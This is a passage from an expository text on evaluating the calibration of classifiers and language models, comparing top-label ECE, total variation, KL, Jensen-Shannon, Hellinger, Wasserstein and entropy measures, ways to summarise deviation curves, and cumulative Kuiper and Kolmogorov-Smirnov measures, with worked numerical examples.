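An ECE of this kind tests only the confidence in the top answer, not how the model divides the rest of its probability. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* illustrates the risk with a self-driving car whose classifier gives "no creature" a probability of 0.9. The car may need to act quite differently depending on whether the other 0.1 is on "person" or "animal".

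TV is the largest gap in probability over all events, and "the top answer is right" is one of those events. For any given prediction, the gap for the top answer therefore cannot exceed the TV for the whole distribution, but it can be much smaller. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, likewise ranks the error for the whole distribution as at least as large as the error for the top answer.

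*Evaluating model calibration in classification* constructs a model that passes the top-answer test perfectly and fails the whole-distribution test on every prediction. The model chooses among three answers and makes each of these six predictions equally often.

| Predicted probabilities | Actual frequencies | TV |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.10 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.10 |
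| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.10 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.10 |

The top answer always has a probability of 0.6. It is right 60%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 50% of the time in the six rows, which averages to 60%, so the top-answer deviation is zero. The model also passes a class-wise test, which separately compares each possible answer's predicted probability with how often that answer is correct. For example, the first answer has a predicted probability of 0.1 in the top two rows. It is correct 20% of the time in one and never in the other, for an average of 10%.

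Evaluators can also tighten the top-answer test by separating the results according to which answer the model gave. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) argues for this because users always see the confidence together with the answer. An example from *Evaluating model calibration in classification* shows the difference. Half the time, a model predicts (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the actual frequencies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The other half, it predicts (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) and the actual frequencies are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Over all predictions, the top answer is right 60% of the time, which matches the model's confidence. But when the top answer is the first one, it is right 70% of the time, and when it is the second, only 50%. The TV is 0.20 in both cases. In the second case, the third answer is correct 20% of the time, although the model assigned it zero probability.

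Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Full-ECE* that the less likely answers are particularly important for language models, because software often samples from the whole distribution instead of always taking the top token. They also found that a class-wise test of tokens is impractical, because in a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of tokens never appeared and another 41% appeared no more than ten times. They instead pool all the tokens and check whether those with a predicted probability of p are the actual next token a fraction p of the time. This uses far more of the distribution than a test of the top token, but it doesn't test the whole distribution, since the six-row model above would get a perfect score.

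Testing whether a model's whole distribution is calibrated quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible answers grows. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that distinguishing a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of possible answers.

A practical compromise is to test only the events that matter. For the self-driving car, that might mean checking the probability of "person" even when it is not the top answer. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* similarly merges the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, into three groups. With enough data, any gap such a test finds is a lower bound on the full TV. *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (2026) instead keeps the form of the usual test but replaces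 the top probability with other measures of how spread out a distribution is.

### Errors that cancel within a level

The six-row model passes the simpler tests because its errors have opposite signs and the tests average them. Errors can cancel in the same way at a single confidence level. Suppose a model answers two questions, each at 70% confidence. Over many repetitions, it gets the first right every time and the second right 40% of the time. Its accuracy at this level is 70%, so the deviation is zero. But its confidence is 0.30 too low on the first question and 0.30 too high on the second, so the average TV per question is 0.30.

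Averaging can hide distance in this way, but it cannot create any. To prove this, take n questions at the same level. Let Qᵢ be the model's distribution for question i and Pᵢ the true one, and let Q̄ and P̄ be their averages over the n questions. For any event E, the gap between the averages is the average of the gaps:

Q̄(E) − P̄(E) = (1/n) Σ [ Qᵢ(E) − Pᵢ(E) ].

The size of an average is never greater than the average of the sizes, because positive and negative terms can only offset each other. And by the event definition, no gap on question i is larger than TV(Pᵢ, Qᵢ). So

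|Q̄(E) − P̄(E)| ≤ (1/n) Σ TV(Pᵢ, Qᵢ).

Since this is true of every event, it is true of the one with the largest gap, which gives

TV(P̄, Q̄) ≤ (1/n) Σ TV(Pᵢ, Qᵢ).

The two sides are equal when the model never overrates an answer on some questions and underrates the same answer on others. In the two-question example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.30.

A deviation of 0.20 at some level therefore means that the model's confidence is off by at least 0.20 on the average question at that level. A deviation of zero gives no such information about individual questions. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* proves the same inequality for a wider family of distances and concludes that evaluators who use a few fixed bins and a lot of data will tend to underestimate miscalibration. (In small samples, chance errors often push the score the other way.)

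A calibrated confidence is the average of the true probabilities over all the cases with that confidence. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes the common confusion of treating it as the true probability for each case. The difference matters when the mix of questions changes. Suppose half the questions a model answers at 70% confidence concern famous people, where it is always right, and half concern obscure people, where it is right 40% of the time. For a user who asks about obscure people four times out of five, accuracy at this level falls to 52% and the deviation rises from zero to 0.18, although the model has not changed.

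Splitting the answers at one confidence level into subgroups and comparing their accuracy can reveal hidden errors. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this approach to language models. Its estimate of the loss from grouping unlike cases together increases as the error rate varies more among subgroups with the same confidence. Lane describes a reliability diagram that shows two accuracies per bin, for two groups chosen to be as different as possible. This diagram requires information about the inputs as well as the confidences.

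The splitting can go too far. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer is either right or wrong, so its true chance of being right is 1 or 0. A perfectly calibrated model with 70% confidence is then off by 0.30 on seven questions out of ten and by 0.70 on the other three, for an average of 0.42. The model could reach zero only by being certain and right every time, so the measure would test knowledge rather than calibration.

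The gap can be even larger with more answers. *h-calibration* (2025) describes a model that assigns probability 1/10 to each class for every CIFAR-10 image. Since the classes are equally common, its whole distribution is perfectly calibrated, but the TV for an individual image is 0.90 if only one class is right. The paper proposes a stricter condition, that the predicted probability of every set of classes be within a margin h of its true probability. By the event definition, this means the TV must be at most h, and the uniform model fails this condition.

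Calibration can be tested on subgroups of questions, which is more detailed than a single average but less detailed than a separate test for every question. The most useful subgroups are those a user can recognise before relying on an answer, such as questions on one subject or in one language. If a user knows that a model's answers about obscure people are right 40% of the time when it states 70% confidence, they can trust those answers less, but knowing that the model is right 0% of the time on some questions doesn't help if they can't tell which questions those are.

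### Direction and closeness

TV doesn't show the direction of an error for whole distributions either. The model in the marble example gives red too much probability, and a model with the distribution (0.50, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20) gives it too little, but both have a TV of 0.20 from the ideal. The direction matters because users will accept too many wrong answers from an overconfident model and waste time checking right answers from an underconfident one.

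The size of a deviation sometimes shows its direction. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so at a confidence level of 95% the model can be underconfident by at most 0.05, and any larger deviation must be overconfidence. The deviation curve can therefore show much less underconfidence at high levels than at low ones.

TV also doesn't depend on how close one answer is to another. Suppose two models estimate the year of the first moon landing and both give the correct year, 1969, a probability of 0.80. One puts the remaining 0.20 on 1970 and the other puts it on 1492, yet both have a TV of 0.20 from the correct distribution. Closeness doesn't affect TV because the guarantee for decisions has to hold for every set of payoffs between 0 and 1, including those where a near miss is worth no more than a wild guess. When the answer is a year, price or drug dose, a near miss usually does much less harm than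 a wild guess, so TV can be a poor measure of the harm.

For answers in words, the problem depends on how the evaluator defines the answer classes. If "Washington" and "George Washington" count as separate answers, moving probability from one to the other increases TV as much as moving it to "Lincoln". Putting them in the same class fixes this, and merging classes never increases TV, because every event made of merged classes was already an event under the original classes. Merging is less useful for numbers. If an evaluator groups years into decades, 1969 and 1970 still count as different answers, while 1960 and 1969 count as the same.

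## What changes when another distance is used?

Total variation distance (TV) depends only on how much probability is in the wrong place. Other distances also depend on which answers lost probability, how far it moved or how it was spread, so they can differ between two models that have the same TV.

This example uses the bag with seven red marbles, one blue, one green and one white. Model 1, from the previous section, gives red too much probability, and Model 2 gives it too little.

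| | Red | Blue | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both models have a TV of 0.20 from the ideal. The next table adds seven measures. Those that use logarithms are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The Wasserstein distance treats the four answers as ordered, one unit apart.

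| Measure | Range | Finite if the model gives an answer zero? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler, ideal to model | 0 to ∞ | No | ∞ | 0.126 |
| Kullback-Leibler, model to ideal | 0 to ∞ | Yes | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | Yes | 0.076 | 0.035 |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.326 | 0.188 |
| Wasserstein | 0 to 3 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.20 |
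| Squared distance | 0 to 2 | Yes | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Entropy difference | −0.94 to +0.45 | Yes | −0.615 | +0.228 |

Most of these measures rate model 1 as worse, but the squared distance rates model 2 as worse.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

It looks at the ratio of the two probabilities for each answer, takes the logarithm, and averages over answers drawn from P. For model 2, green and white contribute nothing, which leaves

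0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.236 − 0.110 = 0.126.

Model 2 typically gives the drawn colour about 0.88 times the probability it should have, since e^(−0.126) is about 0.88. Model 1 gives green zero probability, even though someone will eventually draw a green marble. Its sum therefore includes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite under the usual convention, as Gibbs and Su (2002) explain in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*.

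Swapping the two distributions gives a different measure, KL(Q‖P), which averages over the model's answers. Green and white contribute nothing for model 1, which never gives them, so the result is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.226. This measure heavily penalises a model for giving answers that are nearly impossible under the ideal distribution, and it becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer whose ideal probability is zero. Almost every language model does this unless the evaluator first rescales the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1.

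Anyone who uses KL has to choose a direction, which *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) considers a drawback. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) recommends the direction from the reference to the model for penalising a model that gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under the reference. Some evaluators instead report cross-entropy, which is KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of the ideal distribution (a measure of its spread, defined below). A perfect model would then score 0.94 on this bag rather than zero.

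KL can be infinite when an option has a value of zero, which is a problem in practice. Lovering and colleagues avoided KL in their marble study because some of their problems included such an option. Zeros are also common when an evaluator estimates the answer distribution by asking the model the same question repeatedly. Even if a model matched the ideal exactly, ten samples would miss at least one of the four colours about 75% of the time, and its estimated KL from the ideal would then be infinite.

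A common fix is to add a small constant to every probability and rescale. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) used 10⁻¹⁰ to remove infinite values from a related measure. With that constant, model 1's divergence is 3.97, but with 0.001 it is 0.75, so the score depends mostly on an arbitrary choice by the evaluator.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance

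The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

M is zero only where both distributions are zero, so no term can be infinite. For model 1, M is (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), and the two divergences are 0.045 and 0.106, which average 0.076. Ruling out green is still penalised more than halving its probability would be, but the penalty now has a limit. The average reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when the distributions have no answer in common.

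Some papers use the square root of the JS divergence. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a paper on validating AI in physics, points out that this square root is a metric. The distance from P to R is therefore never greater than the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. Its maximum value is 0.83. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the divergence in some tables and its square root in others, and warns that the two are not directly comparable. For model 1, the divergence is 0.076 and its square root is 0.275.

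The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² ).

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, which gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. A drop from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the square root by 0.05, but a drop from 0.10 to 0 changes it by 0.32. This is why model 1 scores 0.326 and model 2 only 0.188. Gibbs and Su leave out the factor of ½, so their version runs from 0 to √2. They note that other authors use "Hellinger distance" to mean the square of this distance.

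The Hellinger distance is convenient for a series of independent answers because 1 − H² for the series is the product of 1 − H² for each answer. For Model 2, this value is 0.965 for one draw and 0.965¹⁰, or about 0.70, for ten. KL is even simpler because the values add up, giving 1.26 nats for ten draws, while TV has no such rule.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the answers are. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between answers. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. For answers in a line, one unit apart, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals of the two distributions.

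Colours have no natural order, so suppose the same numbers describe a medical question. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell how urgently a patient needs care, on four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. If 70% of physicians choose home and 10% choose each other level, the ideal is (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). Model 1 moves 0.10 of the probability by two levels and another 0.10 by three, so its distance from the ideal is 0.50. Model 2 moves 0.20 by one level, so its distance is 0.20.

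JS ignores the order of the answers, so moving probability from "home" to "emergency" could count no more than moving the same amount to "within weeks". Linzmayer and colleagues therefore used both JS and the Wasserstein distance on 217 cases where physicians disagreed. The Wasserstein distance also solves the moon landing problem from the previous section. A model that puts 0.20 on 1970 instead of 1969 gets a distance of 0.2 years, and one that puts it on 1492 gets 95.4 years.

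The Wasserstein distance also gives a guarantee for decisions. If a payoff changes by at most 1 point per unit of distance between answers, its expected value under the model is off by at most the Wasserstein distance. TV's guarantee depends instead on the total range of payoffs.

The weakness of the Wasserstein distance is that someone has to choose the distances between answers. *Attributing Response to Context* argues that this choice determines the result for words, because counting changed letters measures spelling, while comparing numerical representations of words measures a fixed similarity that may have little to do with how the model picks its next token. The calculation is also slow for a whole vocabulary, since 152,000 tokens have about 23 billion ordered pairs. If every two different answers are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals TV.

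### Squared distance

The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences, Σ (Q(x) − P(x))². Squaring makes one large gap count more than several small ones with the same total. Both models are off by 0.20 on red, which adds 0.04 to each distance. Model 1's remaining error of 0.20 is split into two gaps of 0.10, which add 0.02, for a total of 0.06. Model 2's remaining error is a single gap of 0.20 on blue, which adds another 0.04, so model 2 is worse, with a total of 0.08.

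*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) calls the squared distance the soft Brier score when the ideal is a distribution of human votes, and describes it as particularly sensitive to overconfident predictions. This is not always true, as the example shows, because model 1 is the overconfident one. The measure is sensitive to whether the error is concentrated on a few answers. It also treats a drop from 0.10 to 0 the same as a drop from 0.60 to 0.50, so it's poor at showing whether a model has ruled an answer out. The choice of distance may make little difference in practice. Lovering and colleagues computed both squared error and Wasserstein distances, and their conclusions did not materially differ.

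### Difference in entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

Entropy(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x).

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely, which for four answers gives ln 4, or 1.386. The ideal here has an entropy of 0.940, model 1 has 0.325 and model 2 has 1.168. Subtracting the ideal's entropy from each model's gives −0.615 for model 1, which is too concentrated, and +0.228 for model 2, which is too diffuse. The other measures in the table don't show whether a model is too concentrated or too diffuse.

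The entropy difference is not a distance, because it can be zero for very different distributions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example of two predictions that have the same entropy as the human votes but different probabilities. Similarly, a model that gave blue 0.70 and each of the other colours 0.10 would have an entropy difference of zero from the ideal but a TV of 0.60. For a bag with 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, Lovering and colleagues report an entropy difference of −0.93 bits both for always choosing the more common colour and for always choosing the rarer one. The TV is 0.34 for always choosing the more common colour and 0.66 for always choosing the rarer one.

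The entropy difference can show whether a model is too sure or not sure enough, which a distance alone does not. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) compared the language model RoBERTa with 100 human votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. The average TV fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22, but the average entropy difference went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model had gone from too sure to not sure enough.

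### How the deviation curve changes

When the only outcomes are right and wrong, TV, the Wasserstein distance and the squared distance depend only on the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Wasserstein distance equals that gap, and the squared distance is twice its square. KL, JS and Hellinger also depend on the confidence level at which the gap occurs.

Models A and B from the first section show how much the choice of distance can matter. The table gives the KL divergence from the observed outcomes to the stated confidence, because the outcomes are what happened and the confidence is the prediction.

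| Model and confidence level | Correct | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| B at 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| A at 95% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| B at 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.184 |

When accuracy is 5 points below confidence, KL is four times as large at 95% confidence as at 60%. At 95%, the model makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies (10% instead of 5%), while at 60% the error rate only rises from 40% to 45%. Switching from TV to KL also reverses the order of the two largest deviations, putting A's at 95% ahead of B's at 60%. At 100% confidence, a single wrong answer makes KL infinite.

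Which curve is better depends on how the model is used. If the harm from trusting the model grows with the number of wrong answers, TV is the better measure. But someone who relies on near-certain answers in a long chain of steps may care a lot about whether the error rate is 5% or 10%, and KL reflects that difference better.

### Inequalities between the measures

The best-known inequality is Pinsker's:

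KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P, Q)², or equivalently TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 ).

Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, point out that Pinsker's inequality does not appear in Pinsker's book, although combining two of his bounds gives a weaker version. Csiszár and Kullback proved the inequality, and Kemperman proved it independently a little later.

Pinsker's inequality lets an evaluator who knows only the KL divergence put an upper limit on the total variation distance (TV), and therefore on the error in the probability of any event. If the KL is 0.02, the TV is at most 0.10. For model 2, the KL of 0.126 gives a limit of 0.25, fairly close to the actual TV of 0.20. Either direction of KL can be used, because TV is the same in both directions. This is useful for model 1, where the KL is infinite in one direction and gives no limit on TV, but the other direction gives a limit of 0.34.

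When KL exceeds 2, Pinsker's upper bound on TV is above 1, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) describes an alternative for large KL values, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). At a KL of 4, this bound is 0.991, so the two distributions must still overlap slightly.

The reverse inference fails. Sason and Verdú note that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV while their KL is arbitrarily large. If an answer has an ideal probability of 0.001 and the model gives it zero, the TV may be only 0.001 but the KL is infinite. A limit exists only if the model gives every answer some minimum probability q:

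KL(P‖Q) ≤ 4 TV(P, Q)² / q.

With a TV of 0.05, this caps KL at 1 when q is 0.01, but at 100 when q is 0.0001.

Hellinger and TV limit each other in both directions. On the 0-to-1 scale,

H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 × H.

If either the Hellinger distance or TV is close to zero, so is the other, but the limits are too wide to convert one score into the other. Model 1's Hellinger distance of 0.326 is consistent with any TV from 0.11 to 0.46. Gibbs and Su prove that the Wasserstein distance is at least TV times the smallest gap between answers and at most TV times the largest. On the four-level scale, a TV of 0.20 allows any Wasserstein distance from 0.20 to 0.60, and model 2 is exactly at the lower limit.

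KL shrinks roughly with the square of a small difference, so ratios of KL values can be misleading. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa with the best classifier realistically possible, which they simulated by drawing 20 of the 100 human votes, and looked at how each one's errors were distributed over the items. The KL between the simulated classifier and RoBERTa was about 170 times the KL between two simulated classifiers, but the corresponding ratio for TV was only 23.

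These formulas apply to published scores only if the definitions and units match. Sason and Verdú leave out the ½ in both TV and JS, so their values are twice those used here. The unit can also be unclear. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) lists a TV of 0.75 and a JS divergence of 0.69 for a random baseline. In nats, JS cannot exceed 0.693 times TV, or 0.52 here, so the JS value is probably in bits.

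### Choosing a distance

For unordered answers such as colours or names, TV is the best default. Baan and colleagues chose it because it is symmetric, lies between 0 and 1, allows zeros and is in units of probability. JS and Hellinger are reasonable alternatives for an evaluator who wants to penalise ruling answers out without getting infinite scores. These distances often rank models in the same order. In the study of German debates, TV and JS ranked four language models in the same order of closeness to human labels when the labels were broad categories, with GPT-5 closest.

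For ordered or numerical answers, the Wasserstein distance is usually better. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on predicting how annotators disagree, used Wasserstein for ratings on a scale and the Manhattan distance, which is twice TV, for other labels. With Wasserstein, the evaluator still has to decide whether the steps between neighbouring answers are equal. For example, going from "within 24–48 hours" to "emergency" may matter far more than going from "home" to "within weeks".

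The Wasserstein distance also does not distinguish between errors in opposite directions. In free conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 rated 25.6% of Linzmayer and colleagues' clear cases as less urgent than they were and 2.5% as more urgent. Telling a patient to wait can delay treatment for a serious illness, while excessive caution mostly wastes time, so a report should give the two error rates separately.

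Rare answers with serious consequences need particular care, as Lane points out for safety-critical uses. Suppose a dangerous drug reaction has a probability of 1%, and one model gives it 0.01% while another gives it 2%. Their TVs from the ideal are almost the same, at 0.0099 and 0.01, but the KL from the ideal is 0.036 for the first model and 0.003 for the second. KL is clearly better here, but it would give the same scores if the reaction were a harmless rash, and 0.036 is small enough to go unnoticed in an average over many questions. The safest approach is to report the model's probability for the dangerous outcome separately, alongside the true one, and to calculate the expected harm from acting on it.

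An evaluator who needs to know whether a model is too concentrated or too diffuse should report the entropy difference alongside a distance. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) takes the absolute value of each question's difference before averaging, which stops opposite errors from cancelling but hides their direction. Reporting both the signed and the absolute average avoids this. If the signed average is near zero and the absolute average is large, the model is too sure on some questions and too unsure on others, and no single temperature will fix both.

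## How is a deviation curve reduced to one score?

A deviation curve has a value at each confidence level. A single number makes it easier to rank models or track one model over time, so evaluators usually average the deviations or take the largest. Either way, they have to decide how much each level counts, and that decision can change which model looks better.

As an example, models A and B from the first section both give 10% of their answers at 60% confidence, 30% at 80% and 60% at 95%. A's deviations at those levels are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20, and B's are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. In the formulas below, D(c) is the deviation at level c, w(c) is the share of answers at that level and m is the number of levels.

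| Summary | Formula | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Σ w(c) D(c) | 0.17 | 0.09 | B |
| Unweighted mean | (1/m) Σ D(c) | 0.13 | 0.15 | A |
| Area under the curve, divided by its width | ∫ D(c) dc / width | 0.13 | 0.15 | A |
| Root mean square | √( Σ w(c) D(c)² ) | 0.18 | 0.12 | B |
| Maximum | max D(c) | 0.20 | 0.30 | A |

### Averages, root mean square and maximum

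The ECE is the expected deviation of an answer picked at random from the test. B does well because 60% of its answers are at the confidence level where its deviation is only 0.05.

The unweighted mean gives every confidence level equal weight, however many answers it has. B's deviation of 0.30 at 60% confidence now has a weight of one third instead of one tenth, which puts A ahead. The area under the curve also doesn't depend on the number of answers, but it gives more weight to levels that are far from their neighbours. If straight lines join the three points, the area between 60% and 95% is 0.046 for A and 0.051 for B. Dividing these areas by the width of 0.35 turns them into averages.

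It is not always clear which of these scores a paper reports. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, weight each bin by its width and call the result an empirical calibration error, or ECE. With bins of equal width, their ECE is an unweighted mean, while the ECE in the table weights each level by its number of answers.

The root mean square squares the deviations before averaging, so large ones have more influence. It is never smaller than the ECE, and the two are equal only if the deviation is the same size at every level the model uses. A's root mean square is barely above its ECE (0.176 against 0.170), but B's is 29% higher because of its large deviation at 60%. Lane describes experiments on synthetic data in which significance tests based on squared deviations missed fewer miscalibrated models than tests based on absolute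 ones. B is ahead here because of the weights, not the squaring, since with equal weights the root mean square is 0.15 for A and 0.18 for B.

The maximum is the deviation at the worst level. Lane considers it most suitable for safety-critical uses, where a model has to be reliable at every confidence level. However, it may depend on very few answers. If a model gave only one answer at 60% confidence, the deviation at that level would be at least 0.40. An evaluator who reports the maximum should therefore set a minimum number of answers per level.

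A percentile is less extreme than the maximum. For example, the median deviation over all answers is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B. In simulations that Lane reviews, however, an average over all answers behaved more consistently than percentiles or the maximum.

### Which weights suit which question?

The ECE's weights are right for a user whose questions resemble the test. If the user's questions are harder, the models may give more answers at low confidence, which can change the ranking of A and B. Suppose both models gave 30% of their answers at 60% confidence, 30% at 80% and 40% at 95%, with the same accuracy at each level as before. Both would then have an ECE of 0.14, and any further shift of answers from 95% to 60% would give A the lower ECE.

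An evaluator who knows how people will use the model can choose weights to suit that use. A hospital that acts only on answers at 95% confidence should put all the weight on that level, which favours B. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) shows how to give each observation its own weight in a calibration score, and applies the method to survey data from the US Census Bureau. The same method could weight a test set to match the mix of questions that a model gets in practice.

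When the experimenter chooses the levels, the number of answers at each level is set by the test's design, not by the model. In a test made of marble problems, for example, the experimenter decides how many bags of each kind to include. Suppose a model has a deviation of 0.40 on nearly even bags and 0.05 on lopsided ones. Its average deviation is 0.365 on a test with 90 nearly even bags and 10 lopsided ones, but 0.085 on a test with 10 nearly even bags and 90 lopsided ones. Weighting the two kinds equally gives 0.225 on both tests, so equal weights are the better default for known-chance tasks, unless the experimenter knows how often each kind of problem occurs in practice.

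When the model chooses the levels, the shares are part of its behaviour, and a level it hardly uses matters little to its users. Equal weights can then give a few answers far too much influence. If B gave one more answer, at 30% confidence, and got it right, the deviation at that new level would be 0.70. B's unweighted mean would rise from 0.15 to 0.29, while its ECE would stay at 0.09. Lane describes a compromise that gives equal weight to every bin with at least a minimum number of answers. This avoids the problem but leaves out the sparse bins.

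Equal weights sometimes make sense even when the model sets the confidence levels. Programs that detect objects in images often report a huge number of possible objects at very low confidence. These would dominate an ECE, so one score that Lane reviews weights every bin equally.

Weighting by share also has a drawback when the model chooses the levels, because the model then influences the weights as well as the deviations. If A stated 70% for every answer, its ECE would fall from 0.17 to zero, but its confidence would be uninformative.

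### Signed errors and running totals

The summaries so far ignore the direction of the errors. The signed mean keeps it:

signed mean = Σ w(c) × (accuracy at level c − c).

The signed mean is negative when a model is overconfident on average. It is −0.17 for A and −0.09 for B, the same size as their ECEs, because both models are overconfident at every level. If a model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, the errors partly cancel and the signed mean is closer to zero than the ECE. Lane recommends comparing the two scores to detect this.

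Take a model M, which uses the same levels in the same shares but makes errors in both directions.

| Confidence level | Share of answers | Correct | Signed error | Share × error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 80% | +0.20 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 80% | 30% | 90% | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| 95% | 60% | 80% | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

M's ECE is 0.14, but its signed mean is −0.04. An evaluator who saw only the signed means would think M is much better calibrated than B, even though M's ECE is higher.

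Cumulative measures use the running total in the last column. To calculate them for a real test, sort the N answers from the lowest confidence to the highest. Let yᵢ be 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let cᵢ be its confidence. After k answers, the running total is

C_k = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ), summed over the first k answers.

The running total, plotted against the share of answers included so far, stays close to zero for a calibrated model. The curve slopes down where the model is overconfident and up where it is underconfident. Its slope over any stretch is the average signed error of the answers in that stretch.

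Two common measures summarise this plot. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure is the furthest the running total gets from zero in either direction. The Kuiper measure is the highest value minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. For M, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure is 0.05 and the Kuiper measure is 0.05 − (−0.04) = 0.09. For A and B, both measures equal the ECE because the running total only falls.

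Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues point out that the Kuiper measure is the largest total error, ignoring its sign, over any unbroken range of confidence levels. M's score of 0.09 comes entirely from the answers at 95%, where the model is overconfident.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure depends on where the running total starts. If we add up M's errors from the highest confidence to the lowest, the running total is −0.09, then −0.06, then −0.04. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure rises from 0.05 to 0.09, while the Kuiper measure stays at 0.09. Tygert calls the Kuiper measure modestly preferable for this reason.

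Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues computed both measures for the image classifier ResNet18 on about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Both came to 0.033, which means the running total stayed on one side of zero. The plot showed that the classifier was well calibrated on the third of the images where its confidence was at least 0.97, which they found hard to see in the reliability diagrams. For the 1,300 images of one rattlesnake species, the measures were 0.071 and 0.108, so the running total went well above and below zero.

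The main advantage of cumulative measures is that they need no bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that they should become standard, partly because an analyst who chooses the bins can change an ECE, deliberately or not. This matters particularly if a regulator uses the score. (The next section covers how much grouping distorts a score.)

Cumulative measures can still miss real errors if the errors change sign from one level to the next. Suppose a model gives a quarter of its answers at each of four levels, and its signed errors are +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 and −0.10. Its ECE is 0.10, but its Kuiper measure is only 0.025. Random errors tend to cancel in the same way, so the running total is less sensitive to noise. But real errors could also alternate in sign if a model uses certain round numbers differently from the numbers around them.

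### What an average can hide

Errors don't have to cancel for an average to hide them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and is perfectly calibrated on 980 of them. It gives the other 20 at 99% confidence and gets only ten right. The deviation at that level is 0.49, a serious failure for anyone who relies on near-certain answers, but the ECE is

0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098.

The model with the narrow failure has an ECE of 0.0098, almost the same as a model with a deviation of 0.01 at every level. Its Kuiper measure is also 0.0098, so that measure does not reveal the failure either. The root mean square distinguishes the two models better, at 0.069 against 0.01, and the maximum distinguishes them much more clearly, at 0.49 against 0.01.

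### The miscalibration area

Some models predict a number, such as the energy of a molecule, with a range around it. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The confidence level is this stated coverage, and the deviation at each level is the difference between it and the share of true values that the intervals actually contain. Plotting actual coverage against stated coverage gives a calibration curve, and the area between this curve and the diagonal is the miscalibration area.

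Suppose a model's 50% intervals contain the true value 40% of the time, its 75% intervals 60% of the time and its 95% intervals 80% of the time. The deviations are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15. The deviation is zero at 0% and 100%, where the curve starts and ends. If straight lines join the points, the miscalibration area is 0.09.

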